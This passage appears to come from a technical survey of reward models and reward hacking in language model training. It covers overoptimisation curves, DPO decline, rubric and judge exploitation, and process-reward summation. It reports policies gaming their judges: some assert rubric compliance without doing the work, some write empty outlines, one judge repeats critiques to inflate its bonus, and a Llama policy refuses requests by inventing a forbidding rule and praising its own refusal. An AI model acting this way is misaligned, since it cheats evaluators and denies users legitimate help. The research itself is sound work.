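Newer judges may be harder to fool. Lyu and colleagues tested seven judges on 471 maths problems, and the only one from 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted essentially just one of the 14 kinds of answer. But xVerify, an older verifier, accepted each kind on at most 0.4% of the problems, so a judge doesn't have to be new or large to resist being fooled. Acceptance rates can also depend heavily on the set-up. Qwen2.5 7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of Lyu and colleagues' problems, but on no more than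 24% of any set of questions when Zhao and colleagues asked for an immediate verdict. A developer would therefore have to test a judge with the prompt and kind of problem planned for training.

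## What happens when a policy is trained against each kind?

A ranking test uses a fixed set of answers, but in training the policy keeps writing new ones and moves towards whatever earns a high reward, including answers that the reward model overrates. Reward and quality usually rise together at first. Later, quality levels off and then falls while the reward keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it strictly, as the stage at which a higher reward means lower true quality. Reward hacking is a broader term that also covers gains in reward that leave quality unchanged.

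### The rise and fall with classifiers

Measuring the fall takes a very large number of quality judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense by using a large classifier instead of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller classifiers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised policies against the smaller classifiers and scored the results with the gold model.

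They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the square root of the KL divergence:

$$d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

With the gold reward set to zero at the start, it followed one curve for best-of-n selection and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here α describes the initial gain and β how strongly the curve bends down. In a hypothetical case with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward under best-of-n is 0.8 at d = 1, peaks at 1.25 at d = 2.5, and falls back to 0.8 at d = 4.

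For best-of-n, the distance d depends only on the number of answers, because the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. A distance of 2.5 corresponds to about 1,400 answers per prompt. With 16 answers, d is about 1.35 and quality is still rising. With 60,000, d is 3.16 and the gold reward has fallen to 1.16. In this example, a user who picks from a few dozen answers therefore stays well short of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

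The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is about 2.7 for α = 1 and β = 0.5. The coefficients differ between the two methods, so each method needs its own estimates. Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further from its starting point for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

Random errors in the reward are not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the reward is true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed around zero. The expected quality of an answer with reward r is then

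$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid r]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\;r$$

If the two variances are equal, quality rises half as much as reward and never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have a different distribution or that another effect is involved. For example, the classifier's errors may grow as the policy's answers become less like the classifier's training data.

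Larger classifiers and more preference data led to higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, classifiers of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance from the initial policy. A KL penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve without raising the peak, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

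The gold model and the small classifiers had the same architecture and may have shared some weaknesses. The curves show only the errors that the small classifiers made and the gold model did not.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

DPO gives the policy no separate reward model to exploit, yet its policies deteriorate in a similar way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply other loss functions to the same log ratios, and tried seven values of the penalty strength β for each method. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones.

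For all three methods, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. Policies with the most freedom to diverge did best after a quarter of the training data and got worse during the rest of the first pass. The smallest model got worse almost immediately. IPO declined less than the other methods, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline.

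Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The data therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but don't show which of these two formulas is better.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to a training objective that leaves the policy underdetermined. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log ratios of the two answers in a pair. The following invented probabilities show how little that fixes:

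| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Policy 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Policy 2 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

Both policies make the chosen answer nine times as probable as the rejected one, so they have the same loss on this pair. But Policy 2 has moved most of its probability to answers that nobody compared, which may be good or bad. Ordinary DPO gives the policy no feedback on the answers it now writes, whereas training against a classifier would give each one a score, though the score might be wrong.

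This also explains why the implicit reward's accuracy poorly predicts the policy's quality. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between ranking accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. In 2026 experiments by Curci and colleagues, the implicit rewards likewise ranked training pairs more accurately while the policies improved less.

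The chosen answers often become less probable during DPO training, as in Policy 2, but this doesn't by itself mean that training has failed. Rafailov and colleagues found that quality improved at first as the probability of the chosen answers fell, and declined only after that probability had fallen past a certain point.

The policies exploited length, which explained more of the implicit reward in the smallest model and in policies that had to stay close to the reference model. Penalising length did not prevent the decline, so the policies must have exploited other features too. The experiments used small models and mostly one summarisation dataset, though Rafailov and colleagues saw similar trends with Gemma 2 2B and with data on helpfulness and harmlessness. For methods without a reward model, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* still relies on this 2024 result.

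### Judges that reason before scoring

Gao's set-up also works for generative reward models. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, which rated answers from 0 to 9, and trained Qwen3 models as judges on these ratings. Some of the Qwen3 judges gave a rating immediately and others reasoned first. Each then supplied the reward for three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

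Judges without reasoning produced the same rise and fall as classifiers. Most policies eventually earned the top rating of 9 from their own judge, while their ratings from the gold judge fell. This happened with judges of every size, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak. A KL penalty didn't prevent the fall. The similarity is unsurprising, because these judges compute the reward from the probabilities of the ten possible ratings without writing anything first.

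When policies were trained against reasoning judges, the gold judge's ratings kept rising. The table shows that accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't explain the difference. It lists each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (100 is perfect agreement).

| Judge | Agreement | Gold rating during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
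| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 8B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

The judges that seemed to prevent reward hacking had learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. Judges that wrote about 40 tokens of reasoning before the rating led to more reward hacking than judges that wrote about 200, and judges that wrote nearly 1,000 produced the best results.

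But the policies had not become better at answering. The researchers read 100 answers from a Llama 3.1 8B policy and found that it consistently refused the request, invented a rule that forbade it, and praised its own refusal. The gold judge rated these answers highly, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick. A judge that copies the gold judge's reasoning probably also copies some of its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to exploit one judge can exploit the other.

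The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On the creative writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, which GPT-4.1 judged, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. The policies based on Qwen models scored lower, so the effect also depends on the policy. In this experiment, a second judge would have missed the reward hacking, which people found only by reading the answers.

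### When a judge credits criteria that an answer doesn't meet

A rubric breaks the verdict into parts that people can inspect. For each criterion k, the judge returns g_k = 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. With positive weights w_k, the usual reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The reward can be wrong because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric omits something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three newer models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) formed a panel that checked the answers against the same rubrics.

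The exploitation rate covers only criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, to isolate what training had just taught the policy. It is the weighted share of these newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject. If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 10 and all three members reject criteria with a total weight of 4, the rate is 40%.

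With GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The panel's reward levelled off while the training reward kept rising. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Some of these errors would occur without reward hacking, because a judge can give different verdicts on similar answers and may newly credit a criterion by random mistake. The rise during training is therefore better evidence of reward hacking than the rate itself.

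Medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter policy trained with that judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended.

The judges wrongly credited 53,447 criteria. In 36% of these, the answer met only part of the criterion, such as naming a drug without the required dose. In another 35%, the judge inferred something the answer didn't state. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the specific point required. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions.

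### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

A policy can also assert that its answer is good. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 policies on science questions with Qwen3-32B as the judge. Before reinforcement learning, a policy had learned to imitate complete answers from a larger teacher model, which had seen the rubrics and been told to maximise the score.

After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for phrases about correctness or rubric compliance flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers. In one case, the task was to derive a formula from statistical physics, and the policy's answer received full marks even though it contained only a description of a derivation and statements that the answer was complete and satisfied the rubric.

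Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to ignore such claims and quote the supporting text. The average score over all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The new instructions caused almost all of the drop, and a further check of the quotations lowered the score by only 0.018. The judge could therefore detect most of the empty claims, but the original prompt had not made it do so.

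These claims also weaken the training signal. For 41.2% of the prompts, all eight answers in a group got full marks, so the rubric score no longer differed between better and worse answers.

The policy's earlier training made a large difference. In another version, the policy wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. After the same amount of reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading lowered the score from 0.894 to 0.889. Wang and colleagues suggest that imitating whole answers may teach the policy to make claims of compliance, which reinforcement learning then amplifies. Lyu and colleagues' experiments with empty answers are consistent with this, since a policy tends to exploit the mistakes that its habits already lead it towards.

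Removing the instruction to maximise the score did not solve the problem. In that run, the policy learned to write outlines, with instructions on what to discuss but no discussion. By step 896, a search flagged 42.6% of the answers as possible outlines, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

### When the rubric rewards a worse answer

Even an accurate judge can reward the wrong answer if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel to compare the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

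On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. The rubrics help explain this, because 90.2% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on verified correctness or the absence of a fault. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble.

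Using the more accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B, still reduced the drop in overall quality. In medicine, quality fell by 0.95 points, compared with 2.26 with GPT-4o-mini. In science, it fell by 0.31, compared with 1.65. Judge errors therefore seem to account for much of the drop in these runs, though Mahmoud and colleagues trained each policy only once.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies another cause in how rubrics add up points across criteria. Suppose a medical rubric has four equally weighted criteria: the answer sends the patient to emergency care, explains the urgency, mentions fluids and mentions rest. An answer that meets only the first two scores 0.50. One that doesn't send the patient to emergency care but meets the other three scores 0.75, so the points for easy advice more than make up for missing the most important decision.

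The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with a weighted sum of this kind. They measured coverage with HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, which resemble the training rubrics, and appropriateness with criteria written by physicians and not used in training. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a parent wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained policy replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

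They then changed the training in several ways. Their own method, ProRubric, rewrites the criteria as two to five groups. A group counts only if the answer meets all of its criteria and avoids a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
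| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Original criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shortening the answers or changing the weights made little difference. Combining the same criteria differently recovered 32% to 38% of the lost appropriateness. Adding up the criteria is therefore one cause of the loss, but even the best result was still 17 points below the untrained model.

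Part of the remaining loss arises because scores are still added across groups. If the emergency referral and its explanation form one group and the advice on fluids and rest another, both answers in the example score 0.50, so grouping removes the worse answer's advantage but doesn't put the better answer ahead. Judge errors also contributed. On nearly half of the physicians' criteria after training, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed answers that a stronger judge failed, compared with about a quarter before training.

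The incentive to name items without discussing them was visible before any training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, adding one such item raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as an ordinary paraphrase changed it. This test requires no training, so a developer can run it before committing to a rubric.

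The effect depends on the subject. Appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers have no firm explanation for the improvement.

### Rubric dropout

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by hiding a random part at each training step. They scored all answers in a group on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stayed comparable. For testing, they always used the full rubric.

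Randomly dropping criteria makes an answer's advantage less reliable when it depends on a single criterion. For example, one answer might lead its group by 1 point because of a single criterion, and another by the same amount because of four criteria worth 0.25 each. If the method drops each criterion independently with probability 0.5, both leads average 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the single-criterion lead and 0.25 for the other. A policy should therefore be slower to learn a trick that satisfies one criterion than to learn a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition that their experiments do not prove.

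One study trained Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge on two other benchmarks. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. Because the scores moved in opposite directions, a fixed difference in strictness between the judges cannot fully explain the gap.

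The table shows average gold scores late in training, from step 400 to step 600.

| Policy | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised the late scores by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science, but it hardly changed the peak scores. In science, the 8-billion-parameter policy still lost 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. A developer who stopped training at the peak would gain little from dropout, but finding the peak requires a gold judge that costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

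In the medical test, dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differed most was worse still, with a late score of 27.0. That weighting may have concentrated training on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

Duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If two criteria check for the same thing and the method drops each with probability 0.5, it drops both only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped similar criteria and dropped each group as a whole, which improved the results further at every model size. They ran each condition only once, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

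### Adding up step scores or taking the minimum

Summing step scores causes a related problem in process reward models. If every step scores 0.9, a five-step solution gets 4.5 and a ten-step solution gets 9, so the policy can double its reward by restating correct facts. If the reward is the minimum step score instead, both solutions get 0.9, and the extra steps don't raise it.

Adding steps can also hide an error. In the cable example, the step scores add up to 2.60 for the correct answer A and 1.85 for the wrong answer B. One harmless extra step scoring 0.9 would raise B's total to 2.75, above A's, although B's lowest step score would still be 0.10.

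Reinforcement learning usually credits each step with the rewards from that step onwards, often giving later rewards less weight. *Stop Summation* (2025) proposes PURE, a method that credits each step with the lowest reward from that step onwards. For answer B, without reducing the weight of later rewards, the two rules give:

| Step of answer B | Score | Sum from here on | Minimum from here on |
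|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix costs 10 dollars | 0.95 | 1.85 | 0.10 |
| The pair costs 8 dollars | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 60 minus 18 is 42 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Under the sum, the wrong second step gets more credit than the third, because its credit also includes the third step's reward. The minimum gives the least credit to the wrong step and the one before it. Giving later rewards less weight would reduce the advantage of long solutions but not remove it. If each reward counts 10% less than the one before, ten steps at 0.9 are worth 5.9 and five are worth 3.7.

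The problem also depends on the scale of the scores. Subtracting 1 from every score turns 0.9 into −0.1, so the ten-step solution totals −1 and the five-step solution totals −0.5. The sum would then favour short solutions.

In experiments with three base models, training with the sum collapsed at the beginning. Policies trained with the minimum reasoned about as well as those trained with automatic checks of the final answer, and needed 30% as many training steps. The best policy, based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, used the minimum and added such checks for 10% of the training. It solved 82.5% of AMC23, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, and averaged 53.3% over five benchmarks.

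The added checks reduced reward hacking further, so the minimum alone had not eliminated it. Tiwari and colleagues likewise found that a policy trained on the minimum collapsed to an empty opening sentence. A check of the final answer gives such a solution no reward.

### How soon quality falls and how researchers notice

| Reward | What the policy exploited | When quality fell | How researchers noticed |
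|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Errors not shared with the gold model | Later with larger classifiers or more data | Gold classifier |
| Implicit reward | Length and other features | Often after a quarter of the first pass | GPT-4 comparisons |
| Judge without reasoning | Errors not shared with the gold judge | Later with larger judges | Gold judge |
| Reasoning judge | Weakness shared with the gold judge | Not visible in the gold ratings | Reading the answers |
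| Judge with rubric | Judge errors, omissions and easy criteria | Within 50 steps in one study, after 200 to 240 in others | Stronger judges, physicians' criteria and regrading |
| Summed step scores | Number of steps | At the beginning | Collapse of training |

The times are not directly comparable because the experiments used different policies, tasks and numbers of answers per step. Even within rubric training, the result depends on how answers are scored. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps. The later peaks come from studies that used broader rubrics, where longer and more complete answers can gain points for a while.

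Process reward models have an advantage in detection because most of their tests use maths, where a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. For open-ended answers, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They give the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers are when the policy doesn't see the rubric:

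$$\Delta=\text{average per token of }\big[\ln\pi(y\mid x)-\ln\pi(y\mid x,\text{rubric})\big]$$

A Δ near zero means that the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric in front of it. Within each training run, Δ correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising to the end, so it didn't show that the panel's reward had peaked. But Δ measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't detect faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

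## Which weaknesses appear in only one kind?

Policies have exploited all four kinds of reward model, but some weaknesses come from how one kind is trained or computes its score. Hybrid models can help identify the cause. For example, if a generative reward model that scores steps has a weakness also found in process classifiers, the cause is more likely the step scoring than the classifier form.

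### The scale of a classifier's scores

A classifier's raw scores have no absolute meaning after Bradley-Terry training, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends evaluating the classifier by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and its effect on later training.

The gap between a classifier's scores for two answers gives the probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, according to the Bradley-Terry formula. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives this formula from a more general model of noisy quality by setting the scale of the noise to one. On that scale, a gap of 0.8 predicts that the higher-scoring answer wins 69% of the time. A classifier is calibrated if the actual win rates match these predictions.

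Training can push the gaps far beyond such a value. Each pair usually has one label, and a large model can fit nearly all the labels. The loss falls from 0.13 at a gap of 2 to 0.02 at a gap of 4 and 0.0003 at a gap of 8. A wider gap therefore always lowers the loss, even on pairs people would disagree about. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) points out that the loss also treats slight and overwhelming preferences alike.

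*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tests calibration by converting a classifier's scores for the four answers to each RewardBench 2 prompt into probabilities. It omits two classifiers trained with quantile regression, because their scores can't be converted this way, and plots only the ten best-calibrated models. The plot therefore can't show how well calibrated a typical classifier is. The spread of scores also varies between classifiers. Lambert and colleagues found none whose scores formed a bell curve centred on zero.

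Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, traced the growing gaps to the hidden representations. A gap is the product of three factors:

$$r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)=\|u\|\;\|h^+-h^-\|\;\cos\psi$$

Here ψ is the angle between the classifier's vector u and the difference between the two representations. The length of u stayed near one throughout training, while the distance between the representations grew and became more variable. Hong and colleagues argue that this variability makes classifiers unreliable on unfamiliar answers.

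In one experiment, classifiers learned from answers by 17 language models, with preferences supplied by another classifier, ArmoRM. On new prompts answered by the same 17 models, their rankings agreed with ArmoRM's at a Kendall's tau of 0.705 (1 means identical rankings, 0 means unrelated ones). Agreement fell to 0.587 with answers from four other models.

Hong and colleagues' experiments with other losses only partly support the explanation. A loss that widens the gaps further did worse than Bradley-Terry, as they expected, and one that stops rewarding a gap beyond a fixed size sometimes did better. But a loss that divides out the size of the rewards did worse in every test. They conclude that the size carries useful information and needs only a mild constraint.

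Their own method adds a penalty on the average reward in each training batch of n pairs:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r(x_i,y_i^+)+r(x_i,y_i^-)\big]\right)^2$$

This penalty fixes the offset that Bradley-Terry leaves free. They describe it as a penalty on extreme rewards, but it doesn't limit the gap between the two rewards in a pair. In a batch of one pair, rewards of 50 and −50 incur no penalty, while rewards of 9 and 7 incur a penalty of 64λ. Because the batches are random, their averages stay near zero only if the two scores in most pairs are centered on zero. The scores still don't measure absolute quality, since a pair of excellent answers and a pair of poor ones would both average zero.

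The penalty gave the best agreement with ArmoRM in all of their tests. They then trained a Llama 3.1 8B classifier on Skywork's preference data and tested it on the style benchmark RM-Bench.

| Penalty λ | Wrong answer more elaborate | Same style | Right answer more elaborate | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
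| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The penalty hardly changes overall accuracy. It weakens the preference for elaborate answers, which raises accuracy when the elaborate answer is wrong and lowers it when that answer is right. Shinoda and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a simple length penalty. The policy trained with λ = 0.001 also wrote answers 39% shorter than one trained without the penalty, and its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was slightly higher (9.0% against 8.4%).

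The free offset comes from the Bradley-Terry loss rather than the linear layer, so it isn't unique to classifiers. DPO uses the same loss and drops the prompt-dependent term β ln Z(x), so its implicit rewards aren't comparable across prompts either. Classifiers can avoid the offset by using a different loss. Process classifiers, for example, usually learn from "correct" and "incorrect" labels, which tie each score to a probability. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) compared Bradley-Terry with classification losses in over 12,000 runs and found that classification also works well for preference data.

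### Variable verdicts, ties and self-preference in judges

The weaknesses most often attributed to generative reward models come from generating text, except for order bias, which requires a judge to see two answers at once. For example, their verdicts vary between samples. Voting makes the verdict more stable but not always more accurate. If a judge is right in 70% of samples on one pair of answers and 40% on another, the majority of five samples is right 84% of the time on the first pair but only 32% on the second.

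A judge that writes out its reasoning before scoring can give the same response different scores each time it is sampled. Classifiers, implicit reward models and models that score by the probability of "Yes" without writing anything first don't have this problem. However, Eisenstein and colleagues found that classifiers' scores vary between training runs with different seeds. A judge's variation can be averaged out by taking more samples from the same model, but averaging out the effect of the seed requires training several models.

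Judges' ratings also produce many ties, but a developer can break most of them by using the probabilities of the rating tokens to calculate an expected rating. If a judge gives 8 a probability of 0.6 and 9 a probability of 0.4, the expected rating is 8.4, which ranks the answer above one with an expected rating of 8.1.

Classifiers have almost the opposite problem, because their standard loss has no term for a pair of responses that people judged equally good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the lack of ties among the limitations of the Bradley-Terry model. Equal scores can represent indifference, since they imply a 50% probability that either response is preferred. But if annotators have to pick a winner between equally good responses, training pushes the scores apart.

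Malik and colleagues found that self-preference, a model's tendency to favour answers from its own model family, occurs in other kinds of reward model as well as in judges. Hong and colleagues note that language models can introduce self-preference into preference data when they write or label the answers, so a classifier trained on a judge's labels could inherit the judge's bias. A judge can also treat text it is grading as an instruction.

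### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

Reading a judge's written critique may not be a reliable way to check its verdict, because the critique can be wrong even when the verdict is right. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each judge's critique with the human one.

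| Judge | Right verdicts with a flawed critique |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.6% |
| RM-R1 7B | 44.2% |

In one example, two messages try to comfort a friend who has lost a job. The judge calls one too sombre and prefers the other because it is upbeat, but the human critic objects that the upbeat message dismisses the friend's feelings.

Wang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the small number of possible verdicts. On maths problems, the same models rarely reached a right answer through invalid reasoning, because a random guess at a number is almost always wrong. A judge that picks randomly between two answers is right half the time. If it finds the real difference in 60% of pairs and guesses in the rest, 80% of its verdicts are right, and a quarter of those are guesses.

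These percentages depend on the method of comparison, which Wang and colleagues checked on only 49 hand-labelled critiques. Gemini's best-performing versions agreed with the labels on 45 or 46 of them. A critique can also be sound but raise a different point from the human one, and a flawed critique may still be the real reason for the verdict. To test this, researchers would have to change the critique and see whether the verdict changes.

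Rewarding a judge only for right verdicts gives it no reason to improve its critiques. Wang and colleagues therefore added a bonus when the verdict was right and the critique's main points matched the human ones. For pairs without a human critique, a second reward model predicted the bonus. Across seven benchmarks, the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter judge rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.)

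The benefit of learning from critiques was larger in one selection test. On the coding benchmark HumanEval+, a policy solved 77.1% of problems without selection. With best-of-8 selection, it solved 75.0% using a judge trained only on verdicts and 86.0% using the judge that also learned from critiques. On maths problems, the results were much closer, at 66.0% and 67.6% respectively.

The bonus made it possible for the judge itself to hack its reward. Wang and colleagues first measured recall, the share of the human critic's points that the judge also raised. The judge learned to list too many points, and its benchmark results got worse. They then switched to F1, which also counts unmatched points against the judge. Late in training, the judge repeated the same critique many times. Its bonus rose while its verdicts became less accurate, so they had the model that compared critiques also check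 for repetition.

Neither a classifier trained on fixed pairs nor ordinary DPO can be hacked in this way during training, because neither is rewarded for text it generates. But when Wang and colleagues stopped updating the second reward model in this experiment, its predictions became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed, much as a fixed classifier's scores become less reliable when a policy changes.

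### The reference model behind an implicit reward

Besides its sensitivity to wording, the implicit reward has a weakness that comes from comparing two models. If a user scores answers with a reference model π′ instead of the reference model used in training, the reward becomes

$$r'(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi'(y\mid x)}$$

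The first term is the intended reward. The second compares the two reference models and does not depend on the preference training. In the earlier cable example, answers A and B had implicit rewards of 0.4 and −0.1. If the wrong reference model gives them log probabilities of −19 and −22 instead of −24 and −17, the rewards become −0.1 and 0.4, so the wrong answer, B, scores higher.

Lambert and colleagues tried a similar but wrong reference model and report that accuracy fell to about chance. They give no figures, so the size of the effect for different models is unknown. The added term may also consistently favour particular answers, as the log ratio between a Llama and a Gemma chat model did in Christian and colleagues' work.

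Leaving out the reference model lowered average accuracy on RewardBench by 4.5 to 18.0 points across 14 DPO-trained models. The losses were largest on safety (9.8 to 48.7 points) and difficult chat pairs (9.7 to 30.7 points), while accuracy on maths and code changed little or improved. Without the reference model, the reward is the scaled log probability of the answer, which falls with every additional token.

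When the reference model was left out, accuracy on ordinary chat pairs fell for 11 models but rose by 25 to 36 points for three Qwen1.5 models. Lambert and colleagues note that Qwen's documentation doesn't identify the reference model used in training, so the benchmark may have used the wrong one. But the same three models lost 27 to 31 points on safety and difficult chat pairs without the reference, which a wrong reference alone doesn't explain.

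Classifiers and judges need no reference model. A judge does depend on its prompt, which is also separate from its trained weights.

### When the chosen answer becomes less probable

The arithmetic of a DPO step explains why the chosen answer can become less probable along with the rejected one. Let a and b be the gradients of the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, which are the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make each answer more probable. A small DPO step moves the parameters along a − b, so the log probabilities change in proportion to

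$$\Delta\ln\pi(y^+)\propto\|a\|^2-\langle a,b\rangle,\qquad \Delta\ln\pi(y^-)\propto\langle a,b\rangle-\|b\|^2$$

Suppose the gradient of the chosen answer's log probability is a = (1, 0) and the gradient of the rejected answer's is b = (2, 1). A training step in the direction a − b changes the chosen answer's log probability by −1 unit and the rejected answer's by −3. The step widens the gap as intended, but both answers become less probable. This can happen when the two gradients point in similar directions, as they may if the answers share much of their text.

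The same arithmetic applies to a classifier's last layer, with representations in place of gradients, so both of its scores can fall too. This has no effect on the ranking of the pair and does not require any other answer's score to rise. The implicit reward has an extra constraint, because the policy's probabilities must sum to one. For the log-ratio reward r,

$$\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=1$$

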